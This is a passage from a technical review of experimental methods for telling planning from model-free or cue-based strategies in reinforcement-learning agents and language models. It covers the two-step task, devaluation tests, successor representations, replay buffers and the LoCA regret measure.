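Across 13 models, exploration error (on a logarithmic scale) was strongly related to success (R² = 0.947), but exploitation error was not (R² = 0.006). One sentence in the prompt could change the balance between exploration and exploitation. With no strategic advice, GPT-4.1 had an exploration error of 0.123 and a success rate of 63%. When told to prioritise exploration, it had an error of 0.099 and a success rate of 80%. When told to prioritise exploitation, it had an error of 0.152 and a success rate of 50%.

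Park and colleagues found that models still explored at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness in their output. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached every goal, but in the second half of a run Gemini visited more new squares, while Claude tended to head straight for known destinations. An agent can explore as part of its strategy, so setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee that it takes the option it values most.

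For the key-and-chest agent, an experimenter could calculate both errors in mazes without keys or chests, before and after devaluation. A rise in exploration errors would mean the treatment had affected how the agent moves in general. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates depend on the route an agent takes, so the comparison should start from the same saved positions.

### Reporting probabilities and testing at several temperatures

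The most direct way to find a masked effect is to record what the agent computes before it acts. Many networks output a value for every action, so the experimenter can see the value of A fall from 1.0 to 0.7 even if the agent still takes A every time. Other networks output only action probabilities, which can also be recorded. For a language model, the experimenter can record the probability of the word that names the action, if the provider makes it available. When a model reasons at length before acting, most of the variation may lie in the reasoning, so the experimenter has to estimate the action's probability from many complete runs.

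Values estimated from choices are a weaker substitute. Wang and colleagues fitted a softmax learning model to GPT-5.2's choices in the fixed-order runs and obtained a β of 5.9. When they let the fitted model also learn about the planet not chosen, β fell to 3.3 for the same choices. They warn against treating β as a direct measure of an agent's stubbornness, because it also reflects any source of consistent choice that the fitted model leaves out.

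The experimenter can partly control the rule by setting the temperature. A language model assigns a score to each possible next word, and the program divides the scores by the temperature T before applying the softmax rule, so T works like 1/β. The next table assumes that the choice depends on a single word. At T = 1 the log-odds of A over B are 1.6 before devaluation and 0.4 afterwards.

| Temperature | Share of A before | Share of A after |
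|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

At temperature 0 the effect disappears, and at high temperatures noise shrinks it. For a simple choice like this one, the change in log-odds multiplied by the temperature should be the same (here −1.2) at every temperature above zero. If this product varies, something other than the final random draw is affecting the choice.

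In the earlier planet study, Wang and colleagues raised the temperature of Gemini-2.5 from 0 to 2 and let it choose from a wider range of words. It then switched planets after 51% of its unrewarded choices and 32% of its rewarded ones, and it chose the better planet 65% of the time, down from 98%. Switching so often after a reward suggests noise rather than a search for information. DeepSeek at the same setting switched after only 5% of its rewarded choices. Experimenters should therefore test each model at several temperatures. They should also report invalid answers separately, because counting them as choices would make a model appear to explore more than it does.

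### Running a copy in which nothing changes

Extinction and devaluation each need their own comparison. Starting from the same saved agent, the experimenter can run one copy with X still valued and its rewards still arriving, a second with X valued but rewards withheld, and a third with X worthless and rewards withheld. The first two runs give

effect of extinction = P(A | X valued, rewards arrive) − P(A | X valued, rewards withheld),

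and the last two give

devaluation effect = P(A | X valued, rewards withheld) − P(A | X worthless, rewards withheld).

The first quantity includes any exploration the missing rewards cause. The second is the one that bears on whether the agent acts for X, although exploration can still shrink it, as in the extinction calculation above. The reversal experiments by Wang and colleagues had no run with constant odds, so they cannot show how much of each model's persistence was a response to the change in odds and how much would have occurred anyway.

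If an agent keeps learning after the change, the copies must also start with the same stored experience. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), whose tests include runs with no change, compared a learning algorithm called Disco with DQN, a standard method that learns action values from a store of past experience. When the researchers reversed the controls of a simple game, Disco at first appeared to adapt much better, leading by 0.516 on their measure of performance after the switch. When they matched the size of DQN's store, Disco trailed by 0.090, and when they emptied the store at the switch, it trailed by 0.315. Old experience had evidently slowed DQN's adjustment, and an observer could easily have blamed the algorithm instead.

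## Model-free strategies that look like planning in the two-step task

A devaluation test gives the experimenter only a few informative choices, because the animal soon learns that the lever no longer produces a reward. Researchers who need hundreds of informative choices from one subject often use the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. Every trial includes a revaluation, because a reward or its absence changes the value of an intermediate state, and the next choice shows whether the subject has applied that change to the action that leads there. Some agents that never predict where their actions lead still produce the choice pattern that many researchers take as the mark of planning.

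### The task and its standard reading

On each trial the subject chooses action A or action B. A usually leads to room X and B to room Y, but on a random 30% of trials A leads to Y and B to X. These transitions are called rare, and the others common. In each room the subject chooses again between two actions, each of which may bring a reward. The four reward probabilities drift slowly between 0.25 and 0.75, so the subject has to keep learning.

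Rare transitions separate the two kinds of agent. Suppose an agent chooses A, lands in room Y and gets a reward. To keep the arithmetic short, let each room have only one action, let common transitions occur 80% of the time, and start every value at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, a model-free agent raises the value of A, the action it took, to 0.6. With β = 4 it repeats A with probability 0.60. A model-based agent raises the worth of room Y to 0.6 and works out the actions from there:

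Q(A) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52

Q(B) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58.

When A unusually leads to room Y and the reward comes there, the model-based agent repeats A with probability 0.44, because B is the better way to reach room Y. If A had led to room X as usual and the reward had come there, the model-based agent would have repeated A with probability 0.56. The model-free agent repeats A with probability 0.60 in both cases.

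Researchers summarise such choices by the stay probability, which is how often the subject repeats its first-stage choice on the next trial. In the standard reading, a model-free agent stays more often after a reward, whatever the transition, whereas a model-based agent stays more often after a reward that followed a common transition and less often after a reward that followed a rare one. Researchers accept this interaction, in which the effect of reward depends on the transition, as the mark of planning.

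### Making planning pay

In 2015, Akam and colleagues simulated model-free and planning agents for ten sessions of 10,000 trials each. Their model-free agent credited the reward at the end of a trial directly to the first action. After tuning each agent to earn as much as it could, they found that planning had no advantage in the original task. They then built a reduced version of the task in which planning did have an advantage.

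| | Original task | Reduced task |
|---|---|---|
| Common transitions | 70% | 80% |
| Actions in each room | 2 | 1 |
| Reward probabilities | Drift between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.8 in one room and 0.2 in the other, swapping every 50 trials |
| Rewarded trials, model-free agent | 0.558 | 0.594 |
| Rewarded trials, model-based agent | 0.557 | 0.649 |

In the original task, the two agents' performance did not differ significantly (P = 0.91), and neither did significantly better than an agent that made its first choice at random and learned only in the rooms. People may still plan in this task because experimenters usually explain the rules to them, but an animal or a network trained on reward alone does not have that reason to plan.

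In the reduced task, always choosing the better action earns a reward on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of trials, and always choosing the worse action earns one on 0.32. Based on the scores in the table, the model-free agent therefore chose the better action on about 76% of trials and the model-based agent on about 91%.

### How unequal starting values create the interaction

The model-free agent in the reduced task ignored transitions, yet its stay probabilities showed a clear interaction between transition and outcome (P < 10⁻¹⁰) because of its values before the trial began.

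Suppose room X currently gives a reward with probability 0.8 and room Y with probability 0.2, and the agent has learned values of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With β = 4, it chooses A with probability 0.83. If it chooses A and gets a reward, the value of A rises to 0.76 and it repeats A with probability 0.86. If it gets nothing, the value falls to 0.56 and it still repeats A with probability 0.74. After choosing B, it repeats B with probability 0.26 if rewarded and 0.14 if not. None of these four repeat probabilities depends on the transition.

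Sorting trials by transition and reward produces four groups with different mixtures of A and B choices. A reward after a common transition nearly always means that the agent chose A, because A usually leads to the good room, while a reward after a rare transition often means that it chose B and reached the good room by luck.

| Previous trial | Share of these trials on which the agent chose A | Stay probability |
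|---|---|---|
| Common, rewarded | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Rare, rewarded | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Common, unrewarded | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Rare, unrewarded | 0.95 | 0.71 |

After a reward, the agent stays more often if the transition was common, and after no reward, it stays more often if the transition was rare. The agent stores only two numbers, yet it produces the pattern that is supposed to indicate planning.

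Akam and colleagues found the same false interaction both when the reward probabilities drifted and when they stayed fixed at 0.8 and 0.2. It disappeared when both rooms had a fixed reward probability of 0.5, because neither action was then correct. The interaction was barely detectable in the original task, so they did not think it threatened existing studies of people, but it becomes a problem in versions of the task changed to make planning worthwhile.

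### What the corrected regression repairs

Researchers often analyse stay probabilities with a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of features of the previous trial to predict whether the subject stays or switches. Smittenaar and colleagues had suggested adding a feature for whether the previous choice was correct, that is, whether it usually leads to the room that currently gives more reward. The regression then compares trials only within each group, correct or incorrect. In the example above, this means analysing A trials and B trials separately, and within each set the transition has no effect.

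With this addition, the weight on the interaction was no longer significantly different from zero for the model-free agent (P = 0.67). For the model-based agent, it shrank by about a third but stayed clearly positive (P < 10⁻¹²). When the reward probabilities drifted, a yes-or-no feature removed only part of the false interaction, so Akam and colleagues had to use the size of the difference between the rooms instead. The regression also needs more data, because correct choices and the interaction tend to occur together, which makes their effects harder to separate.

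An experimenter can test an artificial agent more directly by saving it just after it has chosen, making four copies, and giving each copy a different combination of transition and reward. The copies start with identical values, so any difference in what they do next comes from the events of that trial. The regression is still useful for records of past runs that nobody can repeat.

### The last reward as a cue

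Two other strategies in the 2015 simulations also pass the corrected test. Both exploit the fact that A is the better action while room X is the better room. An agent can learn which action to take based on where rewards have been, without predicting anything about A or B.

The reward-as-cue agent treats the end of the last trial as a signal. There are four possible endings, a reward or no reward in room X or in room Y, and the agent learns separate model-free values for A and B after each. It ends up with a fixed rule:

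- After a reward in X or no reward in Y, choose A.
- After a reward in Y or no reward in X, choose B.

Four trials show how this affects stay probabilities. The agent chooses A, makes the common transition to X and gets a reward, so it chooses A again. This time A leads to Y, a rare transition, and Y gives a reward, so the agent switches to B. B then leads to X, another rare transition, and X gives nothing, so it stays with B. Finally, B leads to Y, the common transition, and Y gives nothing, so it switches to A. The agent has stayed after a rewarded common transition and an unrewarded rare one, and switched after a rewarded rare transition and an unrewarded common one, which is the pattern expected of a planner.

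The rule also performs well. If X is the better room, the rule chooses A with probability 0.8 whichever room the agent last visited, because X gives a reward with probability 0.8 and Y gives none with probability 0.8. The agent therefore earns about 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.61 rewards per trial, slightly less once the swaps are counted. This is more than the ordinary model-free agent's 0.594, which agrees with the simulations. Training on reward alone could well lead an agent to this rule.

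### Inferring which room is good

The latent-state agent assumes that the world is in one of two hidden conditions, "X is good" or "Y is good", and tracks the probability of each. A reward in X is four times as likely when X is good as when Y is good (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds that X is good by 4. A missing reward in Y does the same, and a missing reward in X or a reward in Y divides the odds by 4. After each trial the agent also allows for a small chance, such as 0.02, that the good room has just changed. It then usually chooses A if X is probably good and B if Y is.

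The next table traces four trials. Each row shows which action each agent would favour next, given the same history. The numbers are the values of A and B for the model-free agent, the values of X and Y for the model-based agent, and the probability that X is good for the latent-state agent. All values start at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.2.

| Events | Model-free | Model-based | Reward-as-cue | Latent-state |
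|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, room X, reward | A (0.60, 0.50) | A (0.60, 0.50) | A | A (0.79) |
| A, room X, reward | A (0.68, 0.50) | A (0.68, 0.50) | A | A (0.92) |
| A, room Y, reward | A (0.74, 0.50) | A (0.68, 0.60) | B | A (0.73) |
| A, room X, no reward | A (0.60, 0.50) | B (0.54, 0.60) | B | B (0.41) |

On the third trial, the reward-as-cue agent behaves differently from the planner because it ignores the two earlier rewards in X and follows the latest one. Akam and colleagues could therefore detect the reward-as-cue agent with a regression that included several previous trials. Each trial's influence on the model-based agent's choices faded gradually over the following trials, while the reward-as-cue agent's choices depended only on the last trial.

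The latent-state agent agrees with the planner on all four trials. It also passed the regression that includes several earlier trials, and it earned about as much reward as the model-based agent. Akam and colleagues note that its belief about the rooms is a kind of world model, which lets it approximate planning with little computation, as a successor representation does. However, it does not predict where A will take it.

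To tell the two apart, Akam and colleagues fitted both agents to the simulated choices and compared how probable each made them. Each agent fitted its own choices better than the other agent did, though the differences were small, especially in the original task. They doubted that this would work as well on laboratory data, which are scarcer and may come from a mixture of strategies. An experimenter testing a frozen artificial agent can collect as many choices as needed, but the comparison can still only identify the best of the strategies they have thought of.

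A better experiment might add a third action that is rewarded on half of all trials, and then make rewards rare in both rooms. The planner stores a separate value for each room, so its values for X and Y both fall and it takes the third action. The latent-state agent stores only one number and cannot represent both rooms being bad, so it should keep switching between A and B.

How likely subjects are to use such strategies depends on how long they train. In most studies, people completed about 200 trials and knew the structure of the task in advance, so Akam and colleagues thought it unlikely that these people's choices came from either strategy. They were less sure about people who had practiced for a long time. Economides and colleagues had found that, after substantial extra training, people kept making apparently model-based choices while doing a demanding second task, as one would expect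 if a fixed response had replaced planning. Animals often train for weeks, and neural networks for thousands of episodes.

### Action sequences, or planning that looks like habit

Planning can also be mistaken for model-free learning. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) examines Dezfouli and Balleine's argument that this may happen in the two-step task. In their account, people sometimes choose a whole sequence, such as "A, then the left-hand option", and carry it out without checking which room they have reached.

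Suppose a planner chooses "A, then left", passes through room Y on a rare transition, and reaches the reward screen, which looks the same whatever the route. The planner's model contains only the probability that each sequence ends at that screen, so it raises the probability for "A, then left" and chooses it again. A planner that chose one step at a time would have switched to B. The sequence planner uses a model of where its options lead, but after a reward it repeats its choice regardless of the transition, which is the standard mark of a model-free agent.

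This works only if the subject sorts endings into "reward" and "no reward". Morris and Cushman replaced the single reward with amounts from −5 to 5. Sorting endings by amount would require eleven end states and 44 probabilities, so it is much easier to remember where each path ends and how much reward that place gives. A reward in room Y then raises the value of that place, and because B reaches it more often, the sequence planner switches to B. In their simulations, the sequence planner no longer looked model-free. People in their two experiments still did, but they also showed signs of choosing whole sequences, so they seem to have used both processes.

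The same ambiguity can arise whenever an artificial agent commits to several steps at once. A language-model agent that writes a script of ten commands and reads only the final result cannot respond to what happened halfway. If a script succeeds through an unlikely intermediate event and the agent repeats it, the repetition does not show that the agent chose the script out of habit. The experimenter can address this by making the agent act one step at a time, or by giving the outcomes different reward amounts, as Morris and Cushman did.

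### A network trained without a model

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) tested whether model-free training can produce behaviour that looks model-based. They used a standard model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network (one with memory), whose input included its last action and the reward that followed. Each episode had ten trials of a simplified two-step task. One room gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities were assigned at random at the start of each episode. Each first-step action led to its usual room 75% of the time, and the usual room for each action never changed.

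Wang and colleagues froze the weights for the tests, and the network's stay probabilities showed what they called a perfectly model-based profile. Without the reward input, it performed at chance. Citing the 2015 simulations, they suspected that their network worked similarly, as a model-free system with a suitable representation of its situation, and they did not conclude that it was planning.

Which of the strategies above fit this result?

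- **Unequal starting values** can explain part of it at most. An agent that learned only the values of A and B would quickly come to prefer one of them and would show some interaction. It would also stay more often after a reward overall, as in the earlier table, and a perfectly model-based profile has no such tendency.
- **The reward-as-cue rule** fits. It would choose the better action on 90% of trials after the first and earn 0.66 rewards per trial.
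- **Latent-state inference** fits too. An agent that was certain of the better room would earn 0.70, so training favours this strategy only slightly over the simpler rule.
- **Planning** fits, with the connections stored in the frozen weights.
- **Action sequences** do not, since they would push the profile towards the model-free pattern.

Stay probabilities cannot distinguish the three remaining strategies, but another test would show whether the network uses the cue strategy. Because the task is simulated, the experimenter can set the outcomes of its random events and give the network two rewards in X followed by one in Y. A network that follows the last reward will choose B, while a planner and a latent-state agent will both favour A.

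Swapping the connections at test is less useful for distinguishing a latent-state agent from a planner. A latent-state agent would keep choosing A when X is good, although A now leads to Y. A planner that had stored the old connections in its weights would make the same mistake. The connections never changed during training, so nothing would have taught the network to detect a change, and its failure would not show that it cannot plan.

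In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) ran 35 language models, among them GPT-4, Claude 2 and versions of LLaMA 2, through 20 rounds of a two-step task in which a spaceship takes the player to a planet to trade for treasure. They measured "model-basedness" by the interaction in a regression without the correction. GPT-4 scored well above people, larger models scored higher than smaller ones, and asking five of the models to take a step back and abstract the key principles roughly doubled their scores. These models are now old, but the wording of the task is a problem for testing newer ones too. The prompt lists earlier rounds in the form "boarded the spaceship to planet Y, arrived at planet X", followed by what the player received, and then asks whether to take the spaceship to planet X or planet Y. A model that names the planet where it last found treasure will show the interaction,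 because each planet shares its name with the right spaceship. This is a reward-as-cue strategy that needs no training. Giving the spaceships names unrelated to the planets would force the model to learn which ship goes where, and histories like the one above would show whether it uses more than the last round.

### Reversing the transitions

Akam and colleagues proposed in 2015 to reverse the connections occasionally, so that A leads mostly to Y and B mostly to X. Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021) did this with mice in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. A mouse first poked its nose into a top or a bottom port. Then a left or a right port lit up, and a poke there sometimes earned water. The probability of water was 0.8 on one side and 0.2 on the other, or 0.4 on both. These probabilities and the connections changed between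 blocks averaging about 64 trials.

When the connections reverse repeatedly, the cue strategy does no better than chance over a long training. Leaving aside the blocks with equal rewards, a mouse that follows the last reward picks the better port 80% of the time while the connections are normal and 20% of the time while they are reversed. The simple latent-state strategy also fails, because knowing which side is good no longer determines whether to choose top or bottom. Mice behaved very differently in versions of the task with fixed and with changing connections, which suggests that fixed connections do encourage other strategies.

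The reversals also change how a planner behaves, because it has to keep learning the connections. Suppose it chooses top to reach the left port. If top leads there, the planner becomes more confident in that choice and repeats it. If top leads to the right port, it assigns more probability to a reversal. Common transitions therefore make a planner stay whether or not it gets water, which shrinks the classic interaction.

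In 230,237 trials from 17 mice, rewards and common transitions on the previous trial each made the mice more likely to repeat their choice (p < 0.001 for both), but the interaction between reward and transition had no detectable effect (p = 0.79). An experimenter who looked only for the interaction would have called the mice model-free. Among simulated agents fitted to the same data, the model-free agent showed a strong effect of reward and little effect of transitions, while the model-based agent showed strong effects of both and a smaller interaction. The mice resembled the model-based agent in their response to transitions and the model-free agent in lacking a detectable interaction. The best-fitting model combined the two and added terms for forgetting and a tendency to repeat actions.

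Another result suggests that the mice made some use of the connections. They adjusted faster after the connections reversed than after the rewards did (time constants of 17.6 and 22.7 trials, p = 0.009). Both events lower one port's expected reward from 0.68 to 0.32 and raise the other's by the same amount, so an agent that stores only the values of the top and bottom ports should adjust equally fast to both. Still, the mice were far from ideal planners. At the end of blocks with a better option, they chose it 68% of the time.

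### What a network could still learn from reversals

Reversals exclude one particular table of responses, from the good room straight to an action. A slightly larger table solves the new task.

| Better room | Connections | Better action |
|---|---|---|
| X | Normal | A |
| Y | Normal | B |
| X | Reversed | B |
| Y | Reversed | A |

To use a latent-state strategy here, an agent must track two hidden facts and combine them, because neither alone indicates the better action. Akam and colleagues expected this to make pure latent-state strategies much more complicated. The added complexity may keep mice from using such a strategy, but it is less likely to stop a recurrent network, which may go through thousands of reversals in training and can learn a response to each of the four combinations.

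The table becomes easier to learn if a signal announces each reversal. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* used announced reversals in a two-step task for an agent made of two recurrent networks that received the same input. The first network proposed actions and was penalised for complexity, while the second made the final choice and was penalised for departing from the proposal. Both were trained by a model-free method. With suitable penalties, the final choices showed the model-based pattern and the proposals showed the model-free one. Removing the second network shifted behaviour away from the model-based pattern. This division is informative, but the model-based pattern alone does not show that the second network plans, because a table of eight responses, one for each combination of two possible signals and four possible endings to the last trial, would also produce it.

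To test whether a network uses such a table, an experimenter can leave one combination out of training, such as Y good with the connections reversed. The rule "choose A only if X is good and the connections are normal, otherwise B" then fits all the training data. In the missing combination, this rule gives B, but a planner would choose A, which now leads to Y. The experimenter freezes the weights, gives the network enough trials in that combination to detect that Y is good and the connections are reversed, and records its next choice. A consistent preference for A would be good evidence that the network works out where each action leads. A preference for B is harder to interpret, because the network may have learned that Y is never good while the connections are reversed, and a planner that believed this would also choose B.

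## Stored predictions, replay and learned responses to the devaluation signal

An agent can stop working for a devalued outcome even if, at the time of choice, it doesn't predict where its actions lead. It may have stored those predictions earlier, so it only has to look up each outcome's current value. It may replay old experience between the devaluation and the test to update its stored action values. Or training under many different rewards may have taught it which action to take when it sees a signal that the outcome is worthless. All three strategies can produce the same choices as planning, as can the latent-state strategies in the two-step task.

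Sham changes, ability checks and a second outcome do not detect the first two strategies, because in both the agent does A less often because X is worth less.

### Predictions stored in advance

The successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993, is a table of predicted visits. Its entry M(a, s) is the number of times the agent expects to be in state s after taking action a, with later visits counting for less:

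M(a, s) = E[ Σ γ^t · 1(agent is in s at step t + 1) ].

Here E is the average over possible futures, the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. To get the value of an action, the agent multiplies these predictions by the present rewards r(s):

Q(a) = Σ M(a, s) · r(s).

Suppose action A opens corridor 1, which ends at X, and action B opens corridor 2, which ends at Y. X is worth 1, Y is worth 0.5, and γ is 0.9. X and Y each come one step after their corridors, so M(A, X) and M(B, Y) are both 0.9. The values are then Q(A) = 0.90 and Q(B) = 0.45, and a softmax agent with β = 4 choosing between A and B picks A with probability 0.86.

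Now the experimenter puts the agent directly at X, where it learns that X gives no reward. The agent updates only r(X), and at its next choice Q(A) is 0. *Reward Bases* describes this as instantaneous revaluation, because an agent with M stored can easily recompute its values after any change in reward.

In a second experiment, X and Y keep their values, but the experimenter swaps the ends of the corridors so that corridor 1 leads to Y and corridor 2 leads to X. The agent learns this by starting inside the corridors, with A and B unavailable. Its predictions for the corridors change, but its predictions for A and B stay the same, because each of these is a single number for a whole journey and the agent has not made the journey again. Q(A) is still 0.90, but it should be 0.45 because A now leads to Y.

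The table gives the probability of A at the first choice after each change.

| Agent | No change | X worthless | Corridors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Successor representation | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Model-free, stored action values | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Transition revaluation separates two agents that an ordinary devaluation test cannot tell apart, but only if the experimenter scores the first choices or freezes the weights. Otherwise, the agent that uses M can relearn it during the test. With a learning rate of 0.2, four choices of A and four of B after the swap would be enough to reverse the agent's preference. The agent learns M by the same kind of correction that a model-free agent applies to its values. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* uses this similarity to explain how seemingly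 model-based choices could come from model-free mechanisms.

A test that changes only a reward can also distinguish a planner from an agent with a successor representation, which stores predictions based on the agent's usual behavior. Suppose corridor 1 ends in two doors, one to X (worth 1) and one to Z (worth 0.6), and the agent has always taken the door to X, so M(A, Z) is zero. If X becomes worthless, a planner can take the door to Z instead. It values A at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, still more than B, and chooses A with probability 0.59. The agent with stored predictions values A at 0 and chooses it with probability 0.14. In this design, a large fall in choices of A is evidence against planning.

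In the maze game, the experimenter could let round keys open either a red chest or a less valuable green one, and square keys open a blue chest worth less than both. After red chests become worthless, a planner should still prefer round keys.

### Reward and transition revaluation in people

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, ran both kinds of revaluation on people. Carvalho and colleagues describe the design. Participants first saw two sequences of stimuli, which can be numbered 1 to 6. Stimulus 1 led to 3, then to 5 and $10, and stimulus 2 led to 4, then to 6 and $1. They learned to prefer 1. Then they saw only the second half of each sequence, with one of two changes:

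- **Reward revaluation:** 3 still led to 5 and 4 to 6, but 5 now paid $1 and 6 paid $10.
- **Transition revaluation:** 5 still paid $10 and 6 paid $1, but 3 now led to 6 and 4 to 5.

Finally, people chose between starting states 1 and 2, which they had not seen since the change. After either change, 2 was the better start. People adjusted after both changes, which a pure successor representation cannot do, but they adjusted significantly better after reward revaluation, a difference that a simple planner would not show.

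A planner that learned new rewards faster than new transitions would show the same difference. To rule this out, Momennejad and colleagues added a version in which participants chose their own path during learning and came to avoid a poor ending. The researchers then made that ending valuable. Only a reward had changed, so a planner that learns rewards quickly should have adapted. An agent with stored predictions would miss the change, because its predictions give little weight to an ending it avoids. People did about as well as after transition revaluation and significantly worse than after ordinary reward revaluation. The researchers concluded that people combine a model of the world with stored predictions.

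This last comparison is open to doubt because people had avoided the poor ending and so had seen less of it. A planner with a weak memory of that path might fail too. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* shows one way to check. It relates how often each participant took the worst path during learning to how readily they changed their choice when that path became the best.

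The experimenter can avoid the problem with an artificial agent by forcing it down every path equally often at some point in training. But a successor representation learned partly from these forced visits will include some expected visits to the ending that the agent avoids when it chooses freely.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers have traditionally taken success in both conditions as a measure of model-based learning, because the starting stimuli do not reappear until the final choice. An agent that replays its memories before that choice would also succeed in both.

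### Replaying old experience

Many reinforcement-learning programs keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which they draw samples to learn from again. Each record holds a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation. Take the two corridors once more, with an ordinary model-free agent whose stored values are 0.90 for A and 1 for being in corridor 1. The experimenter starts it inside corridor 1 until it has learned that X pays nothing, and the value of corridor 1 falls to 0. The buffer still holds an old record of choosing A and arriving in corridor 1. Each time the program replays that record, it makes the correction

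Q(A) ← Q(A) + 0.2 · [0 + 0.9 · V(corridor 1) − Q(A)],

where V(corridor 1) is the value of being in the corridor and the 0 is the reward for the choice itself. With V(corridor 1) at 0, the value of A is 0.72 after one replay and 0.10 after ten. The agent has not taken A again, and when it chooses, it will simply read off a stored number. If the experimenter swaps the corridors instead, V(corridor 1) becomes 0.5 and replay moves Q(A) towards 0.45, so this agent also passes the test that caught the successor representation.

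If the program replays the end of the journey before the beginning, the change reaches A in one sweep. In the opposite order, it takes two. Carvalho and colleagues describe a model by Mattar and Daw in which an agent replays the memories with the greatest expected benefit. After a surprising reward, the agent replays sequences backwards from the reward. Cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, replay such backward sequences in resting animals, often after a reward. A rat might therefore lower the value of pressing a lever through replay in the hours between devaluation and test.

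The same buffer can also keep A's value from falling much. If it holds nine old records in which X gave a reward of 1 for each new one in which X gave 0, the replayed value of corridor 1 settles near 0.9 and A keeps most of its value. Some programs relabel old records by overwriting the stored reward with the outcome's current value. All ten records then hold a reward of 0, and the full drop spreads back to A. Two model-free agents with identical training can thus give opposite results in a devaluation test if only one of them relabels its records.

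Freezing the weights at the start of the test prevents further replay but does not undo the effects of replay during the devaluation phase. To prevent those too, the experimenter has to freeze the stored action values before the devaluation and let the agent update only its record of what X is worth. A replay agent's value for A then cannot change, while a planner and an agent with a successor representation will still respond to the devaluation. This requires an agent that stores rewards and action values separately. In a network with a single set of weights, the experimenter can instead delete from the buffer every record in which the agent took A, or freeze all the weights and deliver the devaluation through the agent's input.

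### When the signal is just another cue

An input that shows what outcomes are worth makes the third strategy possible. Suppose a network has trained for thousands of episodes with a display that marks some outcomes as worthless, and the marks change from episode to episode. It can earn full reward by learning to choose B when X is marked and A when Y is marked. The mark then works like a light above the lever that delivers reward. The network does not need to have learned that A leads to X. With its weights frozen, it still switches at the first choice, and its D in the choice test is as negative as a planner's.

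Schulz and Scheuber distinguish between devaluing an outcome silently, by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, and telling the agent that the outcome is worthless. Silent devaluation gives the agent no signal that could trigger a learned response. They also note that devaluation tasks are simple enough for many different mechanisms to solve, so behaviour alone is weak evidence of which one an agent uses. To distinguish between them, the experimenter has to present a situation for which the agent cannot have learned a response in training.

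One option is to test the agent on a combination of marks it never saw in training. The agent has a third action C, which earns an outcome Z worth 0.5. The experimenter marks at most one outcome at a time during training, then marks both X and Y at test. A planner chooses C. A network that learned "X marked, choose B" and "Y marked, choose A" has two conflicting rules and no reason to choose C. But the rules "X marked, avoid A" and "Y marked, avoid B" fit the training equally well and also lead to C. Passing this test therefore excludes only the first pair of rules.

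To exclude the second pair, the experimenter can change which action leads to which outcome. With nothing marked, the agent trains until it has learned that A now leads to Z and C leads to X. The experimenter then marks X. An agent following the rule "X marked, avoid A" will avoid the wrong action, while a planner will avoid C. If the agent keeps choosing C, the result is harder to interpret, because the further training may have taught it only that C yields more reward than before, and not that C now leads to X.

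Experimenters can also use a new outcome, W. The agent learns a new action that earns W, which is always at full worth during training. At test, W carries the familiar mark. No response it learned for X or Y covers this case, so if the agent gives up the new action, it must be connecting the mark with W and W with the action. Its behaviour is then goal-directed, however the network computes it.

A new devaluation signal works only if the agent has already learned what it means. A planner that has never seen a red cross will ignore it, just as a network that responds to cues would. The experimenter can teach the meaning of red crosses in rooms without keys, as with the grey chests earlier.

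All of these tests put the agent in a situation for which training defined no correct answer, so it may behave erratically. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore checks whether agents' choices are coherent. It trained 12 agents to walk to one kind of object and 96 to walk to two kinds in succession, with only one goal object in each environment, and then tested them on pairs of objects. It fitted a score for each object to three quarters of the choices and measured how well the scores predicted the rest. Devaluation experiments can use the same check. If an agent's choices among new combinations follow no stable ordering, a single choice of B over C reveals little about how the agent decides.

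### The LoCA setup

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, took the logic of devaluation into machine learning without any signal. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two places where an episode can end, T1 and T2, far apart. The experiment runs as follows:

1. In phase 1, reaching T1 pays 4, reaching T2 pays 2, and the agent learns from starting points everywhere.
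2. In phase 2, T1 pays only 1. The agent starts only in a zone around T1 that it cannot leave before the episode ends, so it experiences the lower reward but nothing of the rest of the world.
3. In phase 3, T1 still pays 1 and the agent again starts everywhere. The researchers pause its learning at intervals and test it from starting points about halfway between T1 and T2.

The devaluation is partial, since T1 keeps a quarter of its reward, but it reverses the best choice almost everywhere. Van Seijen and colleagues used γ = 0.97 in a grid of 25 by 4 squares. With that discount factor, an agent should take up to 22 extra steps to reach a reward twice as large. It should therefore go to T1 in phase 1 and to T2 afterwards from nearly every square outside the zone.

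The original measure, the LoCA regret, adds up the agent's shortfall during phase 3:

LoCA regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ,

where fᵢ is the share of episodes in the i-th test in which the agent reached T2 before a time limit, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that goes to T2 from the start scores 0. In the grid, a method that learned a model and planned thoroughly with it scored 0, even with a learning rate one tenth of the usual size. Sarsa(λ), a model-free method, scored about 14,900, and Q-learning, another, about 39,500. A method that learned the same model but updated only the value of the square it stood on scored about 1,700. MuZero, a well-known program that learns a model of its environment and searches it before acting, failed to adapt in a small task with a car on a hill.

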